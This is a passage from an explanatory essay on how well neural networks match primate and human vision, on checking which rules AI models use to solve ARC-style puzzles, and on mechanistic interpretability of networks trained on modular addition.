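But the score can depend on things that don't affect what the network does. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* notes that multiplying a unit's output by a constant and dividing its outgoing connection weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. If we do this in the example, tripling unit 2's output, the distances become 5 for cat–dog, 18 for cat–car and 17 for dog–car. Their order now matches the brain's, so the correlation rises from 0.5 to 1, though the network would label every picture as before.

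### Accuracy stopped helping

In 2014 several groups reported that networks trained to recognise objects resembled the visual brain. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results. Daniel Yamins and colleagues used networks to predict the responses of neurons across a macaque's visual cortex. Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte compared networks with human and macaque inferior temporal cortex, using tables of how similar the responses to different pictures were. They found that networks trained on labelled pictures matched the cortex far better than networks trained without labels. A year later, researchers using human brain scans matched a network's early layers to early visual areas and its later layers to later ones.

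Among the networks of that time, those that recognised objects better also better predicted neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A network trained only to name objects even predicted this activity better than one trained directly to predict it. Many researchers concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped IT, and some hoped that engineers building better AI would also produce better models of the brain.

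Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this relationship has since reversed. On Brain-Score, networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variance. More accurate networks have scored lower.

They found the same change in trend in two other data sets. In one, monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes while electrodes recorded neurons towards the back of IT. The researchers tested hundreds of networks from a standard library, of which 111 matched human accuracy at labelling pictures and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3 (2019).

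The third data set came from a game called ClickMe, in which people highlight the parts of a picture they think identify the object. Linsley and colleagues compared maps of what people highlighted with maps of the pixels that most affected a network's decision. A network trained to resist adversarial changes matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variation. The match "dropped precipitously" for networks more accurate than that one.

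Their explanation is that very accurate networks have found visual strategies that brains don't use, such as relying on background texture, statistics of the whole picture, or writing in the picture. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data predicted IT better. Among the more accurate ones, nothing the researchers checked made a difference to how well they predicted IT, including size, number of layers, training data and general type of architecture.

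The evidence that alignment has stopped improving is stronger than the evidence that it is falling. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend lines through the best-aligned networks. Unless the network with the highest alignment score is also the most accurate, every more accurate network will score lower, so a downward turn is partly a result of how they chose the networks. The comparison of EVA-02 with MobileNetV3 does not have this problem, but it shows four years without progress, not a decline. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that scores have stayed near half of the variance for about ten years. He also cites Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, who found that with more training data, networks behave more like people, while their match to neurons levels off.

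Either result poses a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same representations. They speculated that the brain's visual representations are an instance of these. If they were right, the missing half should be shrinking as networks improve.

### Running the prediction backwards

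Predicting neurons' activity from a weighted mix of a network's units can't reveal units that have nothing to do with the brain, because the fitting gives them weights near zero. A network could have ten such units for every useful one and still score well.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) therefore used the responses of neurons to predict those of network units in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 pictures of ten things, such as a bear, a chair and a plane, against varied backgrounds, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic versions. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a conference abstract on the same line of work, describes recordings from 288 sites in the IT of two macaques.

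The networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' units. A comparison between monkeys suggests that this is mostly not due to the small sample of IT, although the 288 recording sites could have missed neurons that correspond to those units. Each monkey's recorded neurons predicted the other's about equally well, even though the predicted neurons were never in the sample used to predict them. If the unpredicted units worked like ordinary IT neurons, the recorded neurons should have predicted them too.

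A later paper, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), uses a score that combines both directions:

combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

If a network explains 50% of the variance in the neurons and the neurons explain 50% of the variance in the network's units, the combined score is 50%. If the neurons explain only 10%, the score falls to 1,000/60, or about 17%, which is closer to the lower figure than to the average of 30%.

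Muzellec and Kar divided the units into common ones, whose responses they could predict from the neurons' responses, and unique ones, whose responses they could not. The common units also predicted behaviour better. Mineault suggests that many of the unique units may respond to fragile patterns like those in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, where a network learned from alterations that people didn't notice. As evidence, he cites Muzellec and Kar's finding that units are easier to predict from neurons when the network has been trained to resist such alterations.

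Other work has found a core of features that many networks share with each other and with the brain. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarity tables of 162 vision models into dimensions and counted how often each recurred. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and related more to what a picture showed. Models with more of them better predicted both macaque IT and people's similarity judgements. This is compatible with the York result. Mineault points out that methods for finding shared dimensions mostly pick up those along which activity varies a lot, so a small common core can coexist with many minor dimensions peculiar to each network.

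### Texture and backgrounds

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes the networks' success at predicting human brain responses to shared representations of texture rather than of objects' overall form. This is surprising, because people nearly always identified the animal by its shape when Geirhos and colleagues showed them a cat with an elephant's skin.

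Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, using an experiment on 57 people. They made two further versions of each of 200 photographs. One was a scramble with the same fine texture but no recognisable object, and the other was the object cut out from its background. People saw each version 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The researchers ran the same pictures through five networks and compared similarity tables for the brain activity and the networks, with some fitting.

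They then used the networks' responses to the scrambled versions to predict how people's brains responded to the original photographs. These predicted the brain responses almost as well as the networks' responses to the originals did, even though nobody could tell what the scrambled versions showed. The match between brain and network was also closest when people were looking at the scrambled versions. Both results held for all five networks.

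The experiment may exaggerate the role of texture. Loke and colleagues made the scrambles with VGG-19, a network closely related to one of the five they tested, so the pictures preserved the kind of statistic that such networks compute. EEG also adds up the activity of millions of neurons, so if more of them respond to texture than to form, the recording may mostly reflect texture. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* proposes instead that EEG picks up the brain's early work of separating a scene into its parts. In that study, networks' early layers predicted EEG better than the later layers that specialise in categories.

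Recordings from individual neurons avoid the problem of EEG, but there is a similar reason for caution. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) re-examined one of the main sets of IT recordings behind Brain-Score, which used images of objects in front of unrelated backgrounds, and found that a good proportion of the networks' score came from the backgrounds. IT neurons may well respond to backgrounds, so a model of IT ought to predict those responses. But the score is supposed to measure how well a network captures the way the brain recognises objects, and a network can get part of that score from the backgrounds alone.

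### Training networks to be more human-like

Linsley and colleagues do not think networks are the wrong kind of model. When they trained networks to base their decisions on the parts of a picture that ClickMe players had highlighted, the networks predicted IT activity significantly better, and adversarial changes affected them in a more human-like way.

Another approach uses people's judgements of similarity. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one that fits least well with the others. The choice among a cat, a dog and a lion depends on whether the person is thinking of pets or of the cat family. The THINGS collection contains about 4.7 million such choices by roughly 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. These objects can form over a billion different groups of three, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. To predict the rest, researchers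 fit 66 numbers to each object so that objects people tend to keep together have similar numbers.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argued that people organise what they know at several levels, from fine distinctions between breeds of dog to broad ones between living and non-living things, and that vision models do not capture all of these levels. They trained one network to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust other, already capable networks. The adjusted networks matched human judgements more closely at several levels of abstraction and performed better on pictures unlike those they had been trained on.

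In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) got a similar effect without training on any similarity judgements. They took an existing network's representations of the pictures in ImageNet and found the direction along which those representations varied most. They split the pictures into two equal groups at the midpoint of that direction, then split them along the next two directions to get four groups and then eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only which group each picture belonged to. With eight groups, a label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories.

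They trained hundreds of networks this way and compared them with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and the odd-one-out data.

| Comparison | Networks trained on as few as eight groups |
|---|---|
| Human and macaque high-level visual areas | Matched or exceeded the same design trained on 1,000 categories |
| Human similarity judgements | Exceeded every other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3 |

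The groups had to be meaningful. Networks that learned groups based on raw pixels, which reflect things like brightness, matched high-level brain areas less well than an untrained network. Mehta and Bonner saw the same general trend with groups taken from DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels. This suggests that the trend did not arise only because the eight groups carried over categories from the human-written labels or captions that their source networks learned from.

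It is less clear that these networks recognise objects more as people do. The THINGS objects range from animals to tools, so broad divisions probably account for much of the similarity table, as the gap between the animals and the car did in the small example. A network that has learned eight broad groups will get those divisions right, but its training does not reward it for telling a terrier from a spaniel, which many people can do. Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests at several levels are better suited to detecting such a difference from people.

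### How much a high score shows

A network can score well on similarity to the brain without being able to recognise anything. In macaque V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, Mehta and Bonner's best-aligned model was an untrained network with random weights. Its score comes from its architecture, because applying small detectors across the whole picture is already somewhat like what V1 does. In higher visual areas, untrained networks score far below trained ones, so the score there does depend on what a network has learned.

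*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compares nine network designs and finds that, after training and fitting, they all predicted human inferior temporal (IT) cortex about equally well. Such similar scores can't identify which of the nine mechanisms, if any, the brain uses. The paper suggests that the networks' shared structure, a series of layers that each apply small filters to the layer before, matters more than their differences.

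A network's score for predicting a brain area may not come from an obvious resemblance between the two. Some areas of the human brain respond mainly to faces, bodies or places, and so do some units in networks. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes a test in which researchers removed all such units from a network and predicted activity in those brain areas from the rest, then tried predicting it from the removed units alone. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

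Defenders of the approach reply that no rival predicts as well. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that earlier models, built around features chosen for being mathematically interpretable, "consistently fell short" at predicting large-scale neural activity. Accurate prediction is also useful in practice, for example in brain-computer interfaces. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023) adds that researchers can assign parts of these networks to particular brain areas, so experiments can prove the networks wrong.

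The defenders are right that a theory that predicts half the variance is better than one that predicts less, and Muzellec and Kar could find units that the brain lacks only because the networks were specific enough to test. But Bowers and colleagues' objection still applies, because a network can predict well without working as the brain does. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

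Better-chosen images can distinguish between some networks that otherwise score equally well. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same architecture on different tasks, such as identifying people, naming objects, or inferring a face's three-dimensional shape, pose and lighting from a picture. Then 864 people ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. With randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no network predicted the rankings significantly better than any other. The researchers then designed pairs about which the networks disagreed. Four networks clearly outperformed the other two on these pairs, but the gap between even the best network's predictions and people's rankings widened.

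A more demanding test is to use a network to control neurons in a brain. In October 2026 the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* described experiments in which Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used leading networks to generate series of images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its normal range. The networks had seemed equally good at predicting the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures, but they differed in how well their images produced the intended firing rates.

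## Puzzles whose hidden rule can be put into words

Some puzzles have a short rule that their designer knows from the start. A tester can show a person or a network a few examples, ask for the rule as well as the answer, and check both. When a network correctly labels photographs of cats and dogs, its method can't be checked this way, because nobody has written down a rule that separates them.

### Drawings and coloured grids

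The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred such puzzles in the 1960s. Each has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two groups. In an easy one, the shapes on the left are large and those on the right are small. The solution to a Bongard problem is the rule itself, so a solver can't get it right for the wrong reason. But someone has to judge whether the solver's wording means the same as the designer's.

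In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that a computer can mark. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same change. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet limited the puzzles to ideas that people probably have from early childhood, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

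Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, with dots for blank cells:

```
    Example 1               Example 2             Test
before     after        before     after        before
3 3 3 .    3 3 3 .      . 2 2 .    . 2 2 .      . 7 7 7
. . . .    . . . .      . 2 2 .    . 2 2 .      . . . .
. 6 6 .    . . . .      . . . .    . . . .      4 4 . .
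. 6 6 .    . . . .      8 8 . .    . . . .      4 4 . .
```

The intended rule is to delete the lower shape. Size can't be the rule, because the deleted shape is the larger one in the first example and the smaller one in the second. But the shortcut "delete the shape with the higher number" also fits both examples. On the test grid, the intended rule deletes the 4s and the shortcut deletes the 7s, so the answer shows which rule a solver used.

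A correct answer on the test grid doesn't rule out every shortcut, because "blank out the bottom two rows" also produces it and fits both examples. To detect this shortcut, the tester would need another grid, perhaps with one shape in the third row and the other in the fourth, where the rule would delete both. However many grids the tester adds, some other rule will still fit them all, as with plus and quus.

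A designer can easily create a shortcut based on the digits by accident. If the designer picks the two colours at random, the lower shape has the higher number in both examples a quarter of the time, and the lower number in both another quarter. So half of all two-example puzzles like this one have a number rule that fits both examples, and that rule gives the right answer on half of all test grids.

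### Right answers from unintended rules

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was still far behind people on such puzzles. By the end of 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles, raising the question of which rules it was using. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined this question by asking three models for the rule as well as the answer.

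The researchers used ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which every puzzle is based on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tests. The models were o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the grids as digits in one condition and as pictures in another. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designers' idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw pictures and wrote down their rule after solving the puzzle.

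The models could also write and run short programs in the condition shown here.

| Model | Right answers, digits | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, pictures | Intended rule given, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People were right 73% of the time, and about 7% of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule.

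Many of the models' unintended rules depended on the digits. In one puzzle the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often, which happened to give the right colour. In another, o3 picked out the odd colour by its higher number. The odd colour had the higher number in both examples only by chance, like the lower shape in the small puzzle above.

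Other unintended rules were closer to what the designers had in mind. Some puzzles show shapes overlapping like sheets of paper, and the solver must find the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on all the test grids for that puzzle, because other shapes cover parts of the bottom one. It would fail if a large, thin frame lay on top of a solid square. In Dennett's terms, Claude had found a real pattern, but a narrower one than the designers intended.

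The gap between people and models may be smaller than 7% against 27%. The researchers could not classify the rules for about 19% of people's right answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If those were like the rest, the human share of unintended rules rises to about 9%. If none of them was the intended rule, it rises to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many people probably wrote carelessly, but the study can't exclude it. People also never saw the digits, so they could not use number shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use them too. Their main point still holds, because others had taken high scores on the digits as evidence that models reason with the ideas ARC was designed to test.

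The rules agreed with the grid the model produced in more than 90% of cases, but they can't be taken as a direct record of how the models worked.

With pictures, all three models gave the intended rule more often than the right answer. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and o3 made a visual error of this kind in almost half of its attempts. A score based on answers alone therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rule when they read digits, and understated it when they saw pictures. Beger and colleagues cite several studies of Bongard problems that similarly concluded that models failed more because of what they saw than because of how they reasoned.

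People and models also found different concepts hard. In puzzles about counting, o3 was right 80% of the time and people 61%. In puzzles about removing stray cells from a picture, o3 was right 46.7% of the time and people 89%. This is partly because the answer to a counting puzzle is often only a short row of cells, whereas removing stray cells requires a model to copy a whole grid without error.

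### Removing the shortcuts

Replacing the digits with symbols such as @ and $ removes any rule about which number is higher and leaves the puzzle otherwise unchanged. Beger and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The drop may have occurred because the model used shortcuts based on the numbers, or because it may have seen many ARC grids written in digits during training and few written in symbols. Either way, most of its right answers on the original puzzles did not depend on the digits.

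Another method is to use more test grids, since a shortcut that works once will usually fail eventually. A rule about numbers that is right on half of all grids will be right on ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. They tested models whose weights anyone can download, which are weaker than the leading ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

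Ordinary slips could produce much of this result, even though it looks like evidence of widespread shortcuts. A model that applied the right rule every time but miscopied one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model with a 63.5% chance on every grid, whatever the puzzle, would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. Results near 24% suggest that the model has found a rule that works for some puzzles and not for others. To separate slips from shortcuts, someone would have to check whether each wrong grid is a near miss or exactly what a shortcut would produce.

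### Scores in late 2026

Leading models have now caught up with people on all three generations of Chollet's test. ARC-AGI-1 is the new name for the original ARC. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by playing.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, last updated its table of results in November 2026. It uses two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3. In the standard one, only the notes a model selects carry over from one move to the next. In the other, the model's hidden reasoning also carries over, using software from the company that made the model. The scores for the standard set-up in the table below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

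| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The human figures are not quite comparable. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They were probably good solvers, because a larger group averaged 64% on an easier public set. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but there may be no one who can solve them all.

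A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs in the games compared with about 500 people who played them. At the end of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in the table, 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when its reasoning was kept between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second set-up the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That set-up is arguably the fairer comparison, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

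Solving a game in few actions is better evidence that a player has worked out its rules than a right answer is. A player with a wrong idea of what a button does will waste moves finding out, and a player who tries everything will waste far more. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won, but found that this was true only of brute-force methods. We still can't tell from this result whether the model divides a game into the same objects and rules as a person, because a rule about coordinates can predict what happens in a game just as well as a rule about walls.

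GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it kept track of the game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records where the player is and that it is carrying nothing. Others are ordered plans for lengthening and shortening coloured bars. A person could play from these notes. They set out the game's rules, but not how the network worked them out.

### Variables inside a language model

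Someone who sees "cat sun cat, pen lip pen, fox map" can guess that the next word is "fox". The rule is that the third word repeats the first, or ABA for short. The rule doesn't mention any particular word, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Many philosophers and psychologists thought that following such a rule required symbols like A and B that can stand for anything, and that neural networks lacked such symbols.

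Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such symbols in Llama3-70B, a language model whose weights are public. They studied its attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information from earlier words to later ones. They found three groups that work in sequence:

| Part of the network | Heads | What they do with "fox map" |
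|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Symbol abstraction heads | Mark "fox" as A and "map" as B, using only how the words relate to each other |
| Middle layers | Symbolic induction heads | Work out from the earlier groups that A comes next |
| Late layers | Retrieval heads | Look up which word is A in this group, and output "fox" |

Training produced these heads without anyone designing them to do this. Fodor and Pylyshyn said an orderly mind must have a part that stays the same wherever it appears, and the heads come close to providing one. Smolensky could still reply that A and B may be only approximately the same from one group of words to the next. Researchers can measure whether they are.

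A network can also give the right answers without any such mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained small networks from scratch on similar sequences. When the vocabulary was small and there were few rules, the networks first solved the task using simple statistics of the items, and developed the symbolic mechanism only with further training. The mechanism could develop without a built-in preference for symbols.

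ABA is a much simpler rule than most in ARC, and an account of how a model repeats a word doesn't explain how it would find the lower of two shapes. The evidence on ARC's own grids is less detailed. Mondorf and colleagues compared the activity that different puzzles produce inside models. They found that it groups puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as moving, recolouring or removing them, rather than by the concepts people had used to organise the collection. So the activity for "recolour whatever is inside the box" tends to be more like that for "recolour whatever is above the line" than that for "remove whatever is inside the box".

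This way of sorting the puzzles differs from the designers', but it is no worse and no less abstract. A person asked to sort the same three puzzles into two piles could reasonably choose either way.

### Explicit programs from unexplained searches

Many of the best systems for ARC solve the puzzles by writing programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on a language model anyone can download. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several copies of the model write programs to turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and test them on the examples. For the games of ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

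A program for the small puzzle might find the connected shapes, compare their heights in the grid and blank out the lowest. Anyone who reads it can see that it doesn't use the colour numbers. The program itself produces the answer, so we don't need the model to explain how it got there.

The network contributes by finding the program. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs using hand-written methods. Every step of its reasoning is readable, and it takes about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. It scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Readable rules are enough to solve the puzzles, since the winning programs consist of them, but so far the hand-written methods for finding those rules are much weaker than learned ones. This is a more precise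 version of the contrast Cheng drew between expert systems and language models.

The same division appears in previously unsolved problems. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He was delighted that his conjecture had "a nice solution", and he could judge that solution without knowing anything about Claude's weights.

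A more far-reaching case came in October 2026 and concerned 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. It consists of a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it:

```
A is yes    or   B is yes   or   C is no
A is no     or   C is yes   or   D is yes
B is no     or   C is no    or   D is no
```

The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Here, setting A to yes, B to no and C to yes works, whatever D is. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but most computer scientists believed that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of *n*, a belief known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

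OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that October. OpenAI's came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's is called *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The square root of *n* is one such exponent, though not necessarily the one in the paper. It is 10 for 100 variables and 100 for 10,000. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm with no human input.

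The algorithm is explicit, like the one-line rule for telling T from L. A person can check the argument that it works without trusting the network that produced it, but nobody has a list of steps for how the network found it.

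## Single tasks traced step by step through a network

For some tasks much smaller than finding a 3-SAT algorithm, researchers have traced how a network gets from input to output. Some of the procedures they found are short and exact, while others are long lists of partial rules.

### Adding on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

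At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Memorisation could not explain those answers, so Nanda and colleagues studied the weights to find out how the network produced them.

The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle:

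```
7  →  (−0.87, −0.50)
8  →  (−0.50, −0.87)
```

It then combines the two points, using rules from school trigonometry:

```
cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1
```

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is three hours round the circle. The network doesn't need a separate step for starting again after 12, because 210° + 240° is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.

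Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score, cos(2π(7 + 8 − *c*)/12), where 2π is a full turn. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 30° per hour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Score, 150° per hour | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
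| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

With 30° per hour, 3 scores only 0.13 more than its neighbours. On a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score more than 0.99, and a little noise could change which answer scores highest. The second row repeats the calculation on a circle where each hour covers 150°, which puts neighbouring hours far apart. Only the right answer scores 1 on both circles, and its lead grows to 1 when the two scores are added. The trained network did the same with five circles.

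Three results support this account. The formula, summed over the five circles, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores for each of the 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 sums. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of those neurons with the expressions, accuracy did not change.

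They also used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five circles reduced the error by 70%.

The account also explains the delay. Between about round 1,400 and round 9,400, the clock procedure gradually formed in the weights while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The network then shed its memorised answers, and accuracy on those unseen sums jumped.

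### The pizza procedure

The clock procedure has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, as in cos *a* × cos *b*, which attention can do in a transformer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock, and in some of them fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input. The networks with fixed attention also learned to add perfectly, but by a procedure that nobody had described before.

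This one also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs that add up to 3 give these midpoints:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 0 and 3 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 7 and 8 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 225° | 0.71 |

Since 45° and 225° are opposite directions, all four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line. The network finds the line nearest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni lies on. This requires only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily, rather than multiplying one input by another.

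The weakness of this method is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The score for an answer is therefore the clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/12)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/12)

The extra factor lets researchers tell the two procedures apart. Zhong and colleagues reduced a network of each kind to a single circle. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on how far apart the two numbers were. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances, and overall it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

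For the single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

When Zhong and colleagues adjusted how much the attention could vary, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. But many networks used neither. Among those that got every sum right, only 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Others arranged them along lines or looping curves, and the researchers left those procedures for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm to cover different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models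 on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the trigonometric rules also appear in an image generator that adds with pictures in place of numbers.

Multiplication on a clock seemed to be a harder case. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on it used nearly every possible circle at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the way researchers had been numbering the hours. On a 7-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

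| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

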